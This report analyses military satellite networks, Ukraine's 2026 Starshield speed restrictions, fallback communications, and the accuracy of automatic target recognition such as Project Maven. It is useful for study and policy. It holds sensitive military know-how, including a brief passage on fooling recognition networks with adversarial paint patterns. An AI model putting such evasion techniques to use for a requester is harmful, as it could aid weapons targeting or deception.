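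Tranche 1 has also had a delay and a parts shortage. Space Systems Command, which buys equipment for the US Space Force, confirmed that the first launch, on 10 September 2025, carried 21 relay satellites. A second launch followed on 15 October, but the third slipped into 2026 because software was not ready, as Machi reported in *Software Readiness Issue Pushes Next SDA Launch To 2026*. The satellites launched in October carried three laser terminals each instead of four because suppliers had delivered too few, according to ISS Tracker's *Optical terminals still a bottleneck in Pentagons proliferated constellation*. They can still join the network, but with fewer routes for data.

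SDA's director, GP Sandhoo, told a conference in the spring of 2026 that the laser mesh was about three months behind schedule. The agency had paused launches to correct faults in the 42 relay satellites already in orbit, out of 126 planned, and Sandhoo hoped to start building the mesh within six months (Breaking Defense, *SDA hopes to bring satellite laser links into use*, 2026). Launches resumed on 16 July with 21 more satellites. Space Daily's *On July 16, 2026, a Falcon 9 carried 21 more satellites* (2026) put the total at 63, half the plan, and described the laser mesh as still unproven. Jewett's *SDA Director Says Constellation's Tranche 1 Checkouts Progressing Faster* (2026) reported that by late August, tests of the newly launched satellites were going much faster than those of the earlier ones.

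In the spring, SDA still expected Tranche 1 to be ready for early use over the Indo-Pacific by early 2027. Satellites can use Link 16 without a laser mesh, so part of that service could begin on time. But without lasers, a satellite over the ocean cannot quickly pass on large amounts of data until it comes within view of a ground station.

### Starlink, Starshield and the Backbone

The Pentagon is also buying a network from SpaceX, which runs the commercial internet service Starlink. Starlink customers use flat antennas that steer their beams electronically from one low-orbit satellite to the next. According to GovConWire, SpaceX has put more than 10,000 Starlink satellites into orbit, each with three laser links, and has hundreds of Starshield satellites. Starshield, the military version of Starlink, includes both satellites that SpaceX builds for governments and a more secure service for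 government customers. Those customers include Ukraine, where users had problems with the service in October 2026.

In May 2026 the Space Force awarded SpaceX $2.29 billion to speed up the Space Data Network Backbone, formerly called MILNET. Breaking Defense's *SpaceX wins $2.29B to speed Space Force's LEO communications 'backbone'* (2026) reports that the design builds on Starshield and that SpaceX must deliver a fully operational prototype by the end of 2027. The Backbone will carry large volumes of data between other satellite networks and to the ground. SDA's relay satellites would probably concentrate on links to users such as ships, aircraft and army radios. A control centre will choose routes across both and move traffic away from congested or jammed links. Viasat, an American satellite company, won the contract for the centre, worth up to $450 million, in November 2026.

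The Space Force has not disclosed how many satellites the Backbone will have. Its budget documents list 13 for 2026 and 21 for 2027, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USSF Gives SpaceX $2.29 Billion for 'Backbone' of New Data Network*. At an altitude of 550 km, those 34 satellites would be too few for constant worldwide coverage, so the Backbone probably also needs others, perhaps Starshield satellites already in orbit.

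### Satellites that cannot exchange data

Two laser terminals can connect only if they encode data the same way and follow compatible procedures for finding each other. SDA wrote its own standard so that several manufacturers could supply its network. The standard's rate of 2.5 gigabits per second is far below the 100 that some commercial terminals reach, partly because military encryption could not handle more. SpaceX developed its Starlink lasers separately.

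As a result, the Backbone is incompatible with the networks it is meant to connect. Newsroom America's *Space Force satellites cannot talk to each other* (2026), a summary of reporting by Breaking Defense, says that the Space Force is considering 12 or 13 translator satellites to link the Backbone with the Pentagon's other communications and missile-tracking satellites. Unnamed sources estimate the cost at about $1 billion, or around $80 million per satellite. Each satellite in SDA's Tranche 1 contracts cost about $22 million, although the $1 billion estimate may include launches and development.

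A translator satellite, which the Space Force calls a Space Exchange Point, receives data through one type of terminal and sends it on through another. Data may have to take a longer route to reach one, and if an enemy disables several, two otherwise working networks lose contact with each other.

SDA was already developing translator equipment in 2022 because many commercial imaging satellites had no suitable laser terminals and were not going to get them, according to Breaking Defense's *Orbit of Babel* (2022). In August 2026, Space Systems Command's *Space Force invests in resilient multi-vendor architecture* announced awards of $12 million each to five companies. The companies are to show that their satellites can exchange data with the Backbone and to begin designing exchange points. These are small contracts for early work, so operational translators are probably years away.

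Buying every satellite from one company would avoid much of the incompatibility, and SpaceX has far more experience with laser networks than its competitors. But the Pentagon would then depend on that company's prices and decisions. Pearl (2026), in *The Future of the Space Data Network*, argues for open standards and several suppliers, and warns against giving up competition to gain speed. The drawback, as SDA's experience shows, is that every additional manufacturer brings another terminal that has to work with all the others.

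### European and Chinese networks

Europe has used laser relays since 2016. The European Data Relay System picks up images from observation satellites by laser and sends them down from geostationary orbit, which means a longer delay. Europe's low-orbit network, OneWeb, has more than 600 satellites at about 1,200 km, but they have no laser links to one another, so each needs a ground station in view to pass on a user's data. OneWeb's owner, Eutelsat, ordered another 340 satellites in January 2026, according to SpaceWar. The European Union is also planning IRIS², a secure network of about 290 satellites for governments and businesses, which should enter service around 2030. The European Space Agency signed 18 contracts for the next phase of IRIS² in September 2026, according to SatNews.

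China is building two large low-orbit satellite networks. The state-owned Guowang is planned to have about 13,000 satellites, and the Shanghai-backed Qianfan a similar number. China had launched well under 200 for each by the end of 2025. It has published little about how its armed forces would use the networks or how well their laser links work.

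## When the satellite link fails or is withheld

In October 2026, Ukrainian drones lost their satellite links in flight, although the satellites were working. Ukraine's forces use Starshield, the military version of Starlink, to connect command posts on the ground and to steer long-range strike drones and some of the interceptors that hunt Russian drones. On the night of 13 to 14 October, terminals began to disconnect whenever they moved faster than about 160 km/h.

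### The October 2026 restrictions

A speed limit on satellite terminals cuts off drones that exceed it but leaves headquarters online. A terminal beside a dugout does not move, and one on a truck rarely exceeds 100 km/h. The Shahed, a propeller-driven attack drone that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities, flies at about 180 km/h. An interceptor limited to 160 km/h can no longer catch a Shahed from behind and has to meet it from ahead.

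The limit disrupted several missions on the first night, according to NV's *SpaceX restricts Starlink use on Ukrainian military drones, disrupting missions* (2026). Ukraine's 7th Corps reported failures near Huliaipole, on the southern front. Some Ukrainian defence sources said links were already dropping at 110 to 120 km/h; h.ua's *White House ordered limits on SpaceX Starshield service for Ukraine, sources say* (2026) compares the accounts. Commanders reported losing drones. Other units cancelled missions, according to a Reuters dispatch in Ya Libnan's *Ukraine says SpaceX hampers drones for attack and defense* (2026).

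Accounts of the speed limit for moving terminals on 15 October conflict. Meduza (2026), a Russian news outlet in exile, reported that the limit fell to 60–80 km/h that day and rose again a day later. But a person in Ukraine's Defence Ministry said on 15 October that terminals worked at up to 160 km/h. Both could be right if the limit changed during the day or differed between areas. The lower limit would have disrupted surveillance far more. A reconnaissance drone searching at 90 km/h, or an ambulance on an open road, would keep its link under a limit of 160 km/h but lose it under a limit of 80 km/h.

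It is still unclear who ordered the restrictions. *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that two US officials and a Western official told Reuters the order came from inside the White House and that Pentagon leaders received a message to slow the service. The officials did not name the person responsible. A senior US official denied that President Trump had made such a request, and the White House separately referred to a technical malfunction. SpaceX did not comment, but its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that the US government owns and controls Starshield, so it decides on any limits.

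Five days later, CBS News' *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say* reported a different account from people familiar with the matter. By then the Pentagon had also rejected the blame. Musk later accused Ukraine of breaking Starlink's terms of service by using the civilian network for drone strikes, which Ukrainian officials disputed in AP's *Ukraine disputes Elon Musk's claim that its military violated Starlink's terms* (2026). That accusation gives SpaceX its own motive for restricting access, which fits poorly with Musk's earlier statement that the government made the decision. Every account of who gave the order relies on anonymous officials or on people with a reason to deny responsibility.

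Trump announced on 22 October that the service was back at full speed and said Musk had "put it back". The next day, the Ukrainian presidential adviser Serhii Beskrestnov still saw no sign of this (Arhirova, *'It wasn’t me, and I don’t think it was Elon'*, 2026). The limits were gone by 24 October, according to Hallas's *Starshield systems unlocked in Ukraine after military restrictions* (2026). Members of both US parties asked for an investigation, but the Pentagon's watchdog refused (AP, *Pentagon watchdog tells lawmakers it won't investigate Starlink slowdowns to Ukraine*, 2026).

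President Volodymyr Zelensky said on 12 November that a renewed Starshield speed limit of 161 km/h had affected the entire front for several days. He said interceptors could not catch Russia's jet-powered drones, some of which had hit their targets (Reuters' *Zelenskiy says Starshield speed limited again, hampering Ukraine's defences* (2026)).

Figures for the October limits suggest a smaller effect on air defence than these statements imply. The Institute for the Study of War, a research group in Washington, found that Ukraine's interception rate for jet drones fell from 77 percent to about 74, according to NV's *ISW finds Ukraine’s jet-drone defenses remain strong despite Starshield problems* (2026). About 26 of every 100 jet drones got through instead of 23, an increase of 13 percent. A change that small could also come from weather or Russian tactics. Many interceptors probably use ordinary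 radio links, which the limits did not affect. The rate also excludes long-range strikes, which depend more on satellites.

### Missile warnings

Ukraine reported a second loss of American data in the same week. Zelensky said on 14 October that for two nights running, Ukraine's partners had given no warning of a ballistic missile attack on Kyiv. American satellites detect the heat of a missile launch. Marc DeVore of Chatham House, a London think tank, said in The Straits Times' *As Ukraine struggles with Starlink and US satellite data* (2026) that Europe has nothing equivalent. A ballistic missile fired from 300 km away arrives in about four minutes, and ground radar may detect it for only part of that time. Without the satellite warning, people have less time to reach shelter and air-defence crews less time to prepare.

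Trump said that the United States was still sharing intelligence. But Reuters had reported that American officials privately threatened to stop sharing data on missile launches while Trump was pressing Ukraine to end its attacks on Russian oil refineries. A deliberate cut, a fault or a delay in passing on the data may explain the missing warnings, but nobody has published evidence that settles which.

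In March 2025 the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week, and Maxar suspended Ukraine's use of a US government account to get the company's satellite images.

### A limit first aimed at Russia

SpaceX introduced speed limits for Starlink terminals over Ukraine in early 2026 to help the Ukrainian side. Russian units had obtained terminals and mounted them on attack drones, which let pilots steer the drones by live video far behind the front. In late 2025 Rubikon, a Russian drone unit, used these drones to attack moving vehicles on the highway from Pokrovsk to Dnipro, which Meduza describes as the Ukrainian army's main supply route in the western Donbas.

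SpaceX can't identify from the radio signal whose drone a terminal is on, but it can measure how fast the terminal moves, so it cut off fast-moving terminals in general. Ukraine also compiled a list of its registered terminals, and SpaceX blocked any not on it. Ukrainian drones kept flying because their terminals had access to Starshield's protocols, which exempted them from the speed limit.

Ukraine's drones then depended on an exemption that someone else administered. A change of settings was enough to remove it, without a jammer or an attack on a satellite.

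### Four ways to lose a link

A jammer 5.5 km from a terminal is 100 times closer than a satellite at 550 km, so at equal power its signal arrives 10,000 times stronger. The terminal's antenna offsets much of this by receiving mainly from a narrow beam pointed at the satellite. Jamming is usually local, and a unit may escape it by moving or by putting the terminal in a pit that blocks signals from the side. In May 2024 soldiers of Ukraine's 92nd Assault Brigade told *The New York Times* that Starlink had slowed severely just before Russian troops crossed the border north of Kharkiv. The soldiers resorted to text messages to share what they knew about the attack.

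A cyberattack can cut a satellite link by disabling equipment on the ground, without touching the satellite. About an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, attackers broke into the management system of Viasat's KA-SAT network through a badly configured remote-access device. They sent commands that overwrote part of the memory in tens of thousands of modems in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The modems could no longer connect, and Viasat shipped nearly 30,000 replacements. The attack also cut off an operator's remote control of about 5,800 wind turbines in Germany. The United States, Britain and the European Union blamed Russia.

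A technical fault can affect every user at once. On 24 July 2025 Starlink failed worldwide for about two and a half hours because of a fault in the software that runs its core network. Robert Brovdi, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, said that the service was down along the entire front and that units had carried out missions without video. A network with thousands of satellites can keep working if it loses some of them, but all of Starlink's satellites depended on the same software.

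The supplier or its government can also cut the link, as in October 2026. Reuters reported in 2025 that Musk had ordered engineers to switch off coverage in parts of southern Ukraine in September 2022, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

At the front, all four causes of an outage look alike at first, because the picture freezes and the drone stops responding. But the remedies differ. Moving the terminal may defeat a jammer, whereas damaged modems have to be replaced. A unit has to wait out a software fault, and only a government can negotiate over a political decision. On the morning of 14 October, a crew that suspected jamming might have wasted hours moving its equipment.

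### Fallbacks and their costs

The ranges and capacities below are typical values. A video stream means 5 megabits per second, as before.

| Fallback | Range | Capacity | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another low-orbit network, such as OneWeb | Wherever one satellite can see both the user and a ground station | Several video streams per terminal | Larger, heavier and costlier terminals |
| Geostationary satellite | A large part of the Earth | One or a few streams from a portable terminal | Half a second of delay between command and picture |
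| Radio relays on masts | About 39 km between two 30 m masts on flat ground | Several streams, fewer after each relay | The enemy can locate and shell the masts |
| Mobile phone network | Near working phone masts | One or a few streams | Poor coverage at the front and none behind enemy lines |
| Buried fibre | As far as the cable runs | Thousands of streams | Serves fixed posts only, and shelling cuts it |
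| Fibre unwound behind a drone | Usually 10–20 km | Full-quality video | The spool's weight reduces the payload, and the fibre can snag |
| Onboard processing with a low-rate radio | As far as the radio reaches | Text and small pictures | Headquarters sees only what the software selects |

Relays are the obvious replacement for a satellite link on land, but their range is short. To cover 150 km with 30 m masts, an army needs one at each end and three in between, and the link breaks if any of the five fails. A relay drone at 3,000 m can replace several masts because its horizon is much further away, but the army has to keep one in the air around the clock, within reach of enemy interceptors.

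Onboard processing keeps some information flowing over a very poor link. A radio that carries 64 kilobits per second is about 78 times too slow for a video stream, but it can send a 10-kilobyte alert with a small picture in 1.25 seconds. The headquarters would still learn about the truck by the barn, but it would have to trust the software's label, which would be harder to check without the video.

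Switching to another satellite network takes preparation. Christian von der Ropp, an independent satellite consultant, told Reuters that Ukraine would have to replace thousands of terminals, because Starlink and Starshield equipment cannot connect to OneWeb. He also considered OneWeb's terminals too bulky and power-hungry for much front-line use. An army that waits until it loses one network to buy terminals for another may have to fight for months without either network.

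### Who decides when the link is down

If the link fails just after headquarters receives the alert about the truck, an artillery commander near the valley might take over the decision. Many armies train for this through mission command, in which a superior states the aim in advance and subordinates choose how to pursue it when they cannot ask. The local commander may have a better view of the valley and does not have to wait for distant approval. But the legal adviser, the specialist who estimates civilian harm and the latest no-strike list may all be at the other end of the broken link.

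The local commander's map also goes out of date. A truck that leaves at 40 km/h can be anywhere within 6.7 km of its last reported position after ten minutes, a circle of about 140 km². After half an hour the radius is 20 km and the area is almost 1,260 km². The truck's symbol stays where it was on the screen, so a commander who has lost contact needs the software to show when somebody last saw the truck.

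Headquarters can prepare for this by writing limits into the orders. An order might allow the local commander to strike launchers in open ground after 20 minutes without contact, but forbid strikes near buildings until the link returns. The superior then makes part of the decision hours in advance, without knowing about the barn. Vague orders leave the whole judgement to someone who may have neither the training nor the authority for it.

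The mission can also stop, as it did for the Ukrainian units that cancelled flights. The crew calls the drone back by ordinary radio, or the drone returns by itself when it loses contact. This avoids a strike based on stale information, but the launcher survives and may fire that night. An enemy who knows that the drones turn back when they lose contact can protect a target by jamming the link.

After losing the link, the machine can continue on its earlier instructions. It finds its way by comparing the ground below with a stored map and attacks the place or object that a person approved before the link failed. If the commander approved a strike on a barn at 14:10 and the weapon arrives at 14:25, a family could have walked in during those 15 minutes. There was formally a human in the loop because the commander approved the strike, but nobody could call it off once the link had failed.

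Without a link, a human on the loop cannot stop the machine, so supervision from outside fails altogether. The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomy anticipated part of this problem by requiring semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that, if communications failed, they would not choose targets that no operator had selected. Even under this requirement, an approved target can change its character while the weapon is on its way.

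Unreliable links give armies a reason to buy machines that don't need them. A drone that recognises its target by itself can keep working when its link is jammed on the final approach or when the supplier changes the link's settings. Each such improvement also removes a chance for a person to intervene.

### Commercial or national networks

The strongest argument for a commercial network is that it already exists, while the European Union's IRIS² is still years away. Commercial customers share the cost of the satellites, and factories produce the terminals in large numbers. Ukraine has fought with Starlink since 2022, and its command posts mostly stayed online despite the restrictions.

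A national low-orbit network is hard to build on a small scale. A satellite at 550 km that serves users only when it is at least 25 degrees above their horizon covers about 2.8 million km², so covering the whole Earth takes at least 184 satellites, even with no overlap. A country that wants constant coverage of only its own territory still needs a large share of that number, because each satellite spends most of its orbit over other parts of the Earth.

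The opposing argument is about control. Bohdan Sas, a co-founder of the Ukrainian drone company Buntar Aerospace, told Reuters that "you can't rely solely on one solution that can be switched off". Andrius Kubilius, the European Union's defence commissioner, called for Europe to develop its own capabilities, and Germany is developing a military satellite constellation. Tucker (2026), in *The US space industry will suffer for Ukraine’s Starlink outage, experts say*, reports that paying customers outside Ukraine are uneasy too. In December, Tucker and Lawrence (2026), in *Ukraine is finding workarounds for Starlink. Its NATO allies want their own*, described militaries rushing to find alternatives.

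Public ownership would not by itself have protected Ukraine. If the order did come from the White House, the danger was a government's control over the network, and a Starshield owned entirely by the United States would have been just as easy to restrict. If Ukraine moved to IRIS², it would depend on European governments instead. Their interests are probably closer to Ukraine's, but the 27 member states can disagree. National networks are also vulnerable to jamming, cyberattack and software faults.

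Ukraine would gain more from a second network under different control than from a change of owner at the existing one, even if the second network carried only orders, alerts and a little video. The two would have to be independent in practice, which is difficult while one company dominates the market. Eutelsat, for example, had booked SpaceX to launch 32 replacement satellites for OneWeb on 30 November, according to SatNews' *Ukraine Reports Renewed Starshield Velocity Restrictions on Military Drones* (2026).

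## How software finds and matches objects in sensor data

In the imagined case, software marked the truck by the barn as a probable rocket launcher before anyone at headquarters had looked at the video. This is automatic target recognition, the use of software to find and label objects of military interest in images or other sensor data. The software can run at headquarters or on the drone.

### From labelled images to an alert

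Developers first need images in which people have drawn a box around each object and named it. A single algorithm may need 10,000 of these images, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of the Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. Labelling is tedious, and the software learns any mistakes in the labels. Manson told The Wire China that Maven first relied on military volunteers, who labelled inconsistently and sometimes scrawled expletives on the images. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which took over Maven's image recognition in 2023, now has a $700 million contract for labelling alone.

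Engineers then use the images to train a neural network, a program with millions of adjustable numbers. The network produces a prediction for each image, and a training program compares it with the human label and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds, the network can process images that nobody has labelled. For each object it detects, it outputs a box, a class and a score, for example a box 50 pixels long, "rocket launcher" and 0.83. If the score is above a threshold chosen by people, the software raises an alert.

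Radar images need more filtering because rocks and buildings can reflect as strongly as vehicles. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the classic three-stage design, which dates from 1993. A fast first scan discards empty background, a closer analysis removes natural clutter, and a classifier identifies what remains. This saves computing time, but the classifier cannot identify a launcher that the first scan has discarded.

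Finally, a person confirms or rejects the label, sometimes hastily. Kraus (2026) recounts in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* that one officer who used Maven described rapidly agreeing with it: "Accept. Accept. Accept."

### Why most alerts can be wrong

Recall is the share of launchers that the software flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of other vehicles that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged vehicles that are launchers, and it matters most to the person reading an alert. It depends on recall, the false-alarm rate and how rare launchers are.

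Suppose that 10 of the 10,000 vehicles in an area are launchers, and that the software has a recall of 95 percent and a false-alarm rate of 1 percent:

launchers flagged = 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

other vehicles flagged = 9,990 × 0.01 = 99.9

precision = 9.5 / (9.5 + 99.9) = 0.087, or about 9 percent

The software flags about 109 vehicles, and roughly ten of every eleven are not launchers. It wrongly flags only one ordinary vehicle in a hundred, but ordinary vehicles outnumber launchers 999 to 1.

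The table below uses invented rates to show how much depends on the threshold. The last column is based on an assumed two minutes of analyst time per alert.

| Threshold | Recall | False-alarm rate | Vehicles flagged | Launchers missed | Precision | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 5% | 509 | 0.1 | 2% | 17 hours |
| Medium | 95% | 1% | 109 | 0.5 | 9% | 3.6 hours |
| High | 70% | 0.1% | 17 | 3 | 41% | 34 minutes |

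A second sensor can greatly improve precision. Suppose a radar with the same two rates examines the 109 flagged vehicles, and its mistakes are independent of the camera's, so that the radar is no more likely to misidentify a lorry the camera got wrong than any other lorry. The radar flags 9.5 × 0.95 = 9.0 of the launchers and 99.9 × 0.01 = 1.0 of the other vehicles. Precision rises to about 90 percent, but recall falls from 95 to 90 percent because a launcher now has to pass both tests.

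The gain shrinks quickly if the sensors make the same errors. Suppose 20 of the camera's 100 false alarms are decoys that also fool the radar. The radar removes nearly all of the other 80, but the decoys remain, so precision is only 30 percent.

| False alarms common to both sensors | Launchers flagged by both | Other objects flagged by both | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 | 1.0 | 90% |
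| 5 | 9.0 | 5.9 | 60% |
| 20 | 9.0 | 20.6 | 30% |
| 50 | 9.0 | 50.3 | 15% |

An outdated database has the same effect as a decoy. If two systems both use a list that includes 20 former launcher sites, their agreement about those sites shows only that they use the same list.

### Matching and combining reports

The calculation assumed that the camera and the radar had detected the same vehicle. Data fusion, which combines reports from several sensors into one estimate of what is where, first has to establish that the reports refer to the same object.

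Suppose a drone places a truck 1,000 m east of a crossroads, with a typical error of 50 m, and a radar satellite places a vehicle 1,080 m east, with a typical error of 100 m. The typical error in the distance between the two positions is √(50² + 100²), or about 112 m. The positions are only 80 m apart, so both reports could easily be of the same vehicle. But if the radar image was taken a minute earlier, a truck driving at 40 km/h could have moved 667 m between the two observations, and almost any vehicle on that stretch of road could be a match.

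A wrong match can make a harmless vehicle look like a target. Radio interception may locate a launcher crew's transmitter only to within 700 m. If the software attributes the transmission to a nearby timber lorry, two kinds of evidence will suggest that the lorry is a launcher, and the real launcher may be missing from the map. If the software fails to match two detections of the same launcher, the map will show two launchers.

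Once the software has matched the reports, it averages their positions and gives the more accurate one more weight. The usual weight is one divided by the square of the error, so the drone's report counts four times as much as the radar's:

(4 × 1,000 m + 1 × 1,080 m) / 5 = 1,016 m

The combined estimate has a typical error of about 45 m, smaller than that of either report alone. A Kalman filter, the standard method for moving objects, repeats this step with each new report. It predicts where the truck should be, enlarges the estimated error to allow for unseen turns and stops, and then uses the report to correct the prediction. The calculated error is too small if the two reports share a fault, such as a map shifted 60 m to the west. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, NGA's director at the time, stressed in GovCIO Media's *NGA Eyes Multimodal AI in Next Phase of Geospatial Analysis* that detections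 without a precise position are a problem.

To decide what the object is, fusion software can use Bayes' rule, which revises a probability in the light of new evidence. It is simplest with odds:

odds after an alert = odds before × (recall / false-alarm rate)

The odds that a randomly chosen vehicle is a launcher are 10 to 9,990, or 1 to 999. An alert multiplies these odds by 0.95 / 0.01 = 95, which gives 95 to 999, the 9 percent found above. A second, independent alert multiplies them by 95 again and raises the probability to 90 percent. If the second sensor examines the vehicle and raises no alert, the software instead multiplies the odds by 0.05 / 0.99, and the probability drops to about 0.5 percent. The absence of an alert is therefore useful evidence, provided the sensor had a clear view of the vehicle.

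The starting odds matter as much as a second sensor. Because rockets came from this valley two days ago, an intelligence officer might estimate that one vehicle in ten there is a launcher. A single alert then gives odds of 95 to 9, or a 91 percent chance, that the vehicle is a launcher. But if the true share is still one in a thousand, the chance is 9 percent, and the officer could not detect the mistake from the image.

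Bayes' rule also gives the wrong answer if the software counts the same evidence twice. US Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to CSIS. With so many sources, two may well carry the same original report in different formats. If the software treats the two copies as independent evidence, it raises the probability from 9 to 90 percent without any new information.

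### How accurate the software has been

Most public accuracy figures for Maven come from Manson's reporting, so articles that give similar numbers do not confirm one another. These articles also rarely define "accuracy". According to Kraus, more than half of Maven's detections in Somalia were wrong during the first trials in 2017. But Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* cites a report of about 80 percent accuracy one week into combat trials. Both figures could be right if they measure different things. If software finds 80 of 100 vehicles and also marks 100 rocks as vehicles, it has found 80 percent of the vehicles (its recall), but only 44 percent of its detections are correct (its precision).

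Even early versions of the software sometimes detected people whom human analysts missed or were slow to notice. During a raid, an algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. Before a planned drone strike, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view. When Maven's team later ran the software on the same video, it detected the man in under a second. These cases show that the software can be a valuable aid to analysts, but they don't show how often it is.

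Later success rates varied by location. According to *Point, click, destroy*, models that succeeded 70 percent of the time in Afghanistan did so only 30 percent of the time in the Philippines. In Ukraine in 2022, detection scores fell to between 10 and 30 percent until developers retrained the software. Long afterwards, it still produced ten false detections per square kilometre, which would be 1,000 in an area of 10 by 10 km.

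Maven's developers had no baseline for human accuracy at first, so they could not say whether the software was better or worse than an analyst. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* summarises a comparison that Bloomberg published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time and analysts of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps did so 84 percent of the time. This seems to be the latest public comparison of Maven with people. It leaves out the software's main advantage, its ability to search far more ground than any team of analysts.

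In more recent statements, officials say little about errors. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* credits Maven with "high accuracy". Whitworth told a conference in May 2025 that Maven had cut one targeting cell's work from hours to minutes in an exercise, as Breaking Defense (2025) reported, but this measures speed rather than accuracy. In March 2026 Manson said in Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine*, that target recognition on the autonomous American drones covered in the book "has not been successful". Manson added that algorithms trained on large amounts of naval imagery could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer.

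A recent European test gives much more detail, but it covers freely available software, not systems in military service. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) ran eight families of detectors on 3,316 frames of military footage from France and Norway. The scenes included snow, rain and vehicles partly hidden by trees. The footage has never been public, so no detector could have been trained on it. The task was easier than finding a launcher because the detectors only had to mark people and vehicles, not distinguish tanks from cars.

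The best detector reached an average precision of 29.3 percent. To calculate this measure, testers lower the threshold step by step, record the precision at each level of recall, and average the results. A perfect detector would score 100 percent, but the score is not the percentage of objects found. A detection counted as correct only if the overlap between its box and the hand-drawn one was at least half of the total area the two boxes covered.

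Small objects filmed from the air were the hardest to detect. On a version of the measure that requires closer overlap, no detector reached 10 percent for them. "Small" meant smaller than 32 by 32 pixels in area, and a truck 12 pixels long in a drone's wide search view is far below that. The scores probably understate the detectors' practical value somewhat, because some detectors found a tank but scored lower for leaving its gun barrel outside the box.

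Extra training on civilian drone footage of Chinese cities raised the best score for aerial views from 18.7 to 27.1 percent but lowered the best score for ground views from 29.7 to 21.9 percent. Liezenga and colleagues concluded that developers still need military images for training. An army with a large collection of such images should therefore get better results, but these scores are a rough guide to what an army can expect if it simply downloads a detector.

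### New terrain, weather and deception

A network learns whatever features separate the labelled objects from their surroundings in its training images, and some of them are accidental. One network learned the contrast between people and the dusty yellow ground they walked across in Afghanistan. That contrast was missing in the Philippines, where people stood in front of green jungle.

Images from Ukraine also contained snow and unfamiliar equipment. The algorithms often failed to recognise tanks and could not distinguish an intact tank from one whose turret had been blown off, so they were useless for assessing damage after a strike. The Americans collected satellite images of the Russian column on the road to Kyiv and had their suppliers retrain the software, and its scores began to recover. But this took time in the opening phase of the invasion, when Ukraine most needed the information.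 On a boat with a single camera, a drop of spray on the lens can interrupt tracking.

Armies can prepare by collecting images before a war. The United States began a large effort in 2023 to gather pictures of Chinese vessels. The company Enabled Intelligence plans to train software on 500,000 hours of drone footage from Ukraine, according to *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* (Hale, 2026). One person would need about 250 working years to watch it all once, and labelling it would take longer. The footage would still contain few jungles or warships.

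Besides building decoys, enemies can exploit the network itself. Someone with a copy of a similar network can calculate which small changes to an image would most lower the score for "launcher", then paint a matching pattern on a vehicle's roof. A person would still see a launcher with odd paint. This is harder in the field than on a computer because the pattern has to work from many angles and distances and in different light. Zhou and colleagues count resistance to such manipulation, and to electronic jamming, among the requirements for a good radar recognition system.

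### Old data that looks current

Recognition software can label an image correctly while the database behind it is years out of date. Suppose an army recorded a building as a barracks ten years ago, and it has since become a clinic. A satellite photographs it today, and the software recognises a building at the right coordinates. The database then marks the entry as updated, but the "barracks" label is still ten years old because the new image confirmed only that the building exists. Press reports link this kind of failure to the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

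Records of how sites are used go out of date faster than one might expect. If 5 percent of sites change their use every year, only 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent, of the records will still be correct after ten years, and a list of 1,000 sites will have about 400 wrong entries. A better camera helps only if someone uses it to check what each building is for.

To show which facts are out of date, a database can store a separate date for each fact about a site, since the recorded position may be a day old when the recorded use is ten years old. The software can then lower the probability it assigns to the older fact and request a new check. This works only if systems keep the original dates when they copy records from one another. Many systems replace them with the date of the copy, and after two or three transfers nobody may be able to tell when a person last checked the site.

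### Scores that do not match the error rate

A network's scores are well calibrated if they match how often its detections are correct. To check this, testers collect all detections with scores near 0.9 and count how many are correct, which should be about 90 percent. Raw scores are not guaranteed to be calibrated, so a score of 0.9 may not mean a 90 percent chance of being right.

In a US Air Force experiment, target-recognition software reported 90 percent confidence but was right about 25 percent of the time. Major General Daniel Simpson described the experiment in 2021, in Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. According to a passage of the story quoted in Slashdot's *An Experimental Target-Recognition AI Mistakenly Thought It Was Succeeding*, developers had trained the software on images of a single missile seen at a slant. They then gave it images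 from another sensor, which showed several missiles from almost directly above.

Scores can mislead even if the images look just like those in training. In a test on 100 launchers and 100 other vehicles, the launcher software, with its 95 percent recall and 1 percent false-alarm rate, flags 95 launchers and one other vehicle, so 99 percent of its alerts are correct. Among the 10,000 vehicles in the field, only 9 percent of its alerts are correct. Developers like balanced test sets because real launchers are too rare to yield many examples, but scores calibrated on such a set are far too high for the battlefield. Correcting them requires an estimate of how common launchers are in the field, which has to come from a source other than the images.

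### What outsiders can learn about testing

Universities and research institutes publish their methods and results in detail, but usually for software that no army uses. Even in this published work, the military images often stay private, so other researchers cannot repeat tests such as the one by Liezenga and colleagues.

Kraus reports that Maven has been exempt from public information requests for years and that its budget is classified. The Pentagon's independent testing office, DOT&E, publishes findings on dozens of programmes each year, but its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) does not list Maven among its department-wide or Army programmes. The report calls for "significant and sustained investments" in facilities for testing AI and other new technology. It also leaves some findings to classified documents, such as the assessment to which the missile defence chapter refers readers.

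NGA has a formal approval process for image-recognition models. MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* reports that the agency had accredited two by 2025, one of them from Maven, using a standard form called a model card. ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* reported in May 2026 that NGA has since invited companies to submit models for a 90-day review. To interpret an alert, a commander would need to know not only that the model was accredited but also its recall and false alarms per square kilometre in similar terrain and weather.

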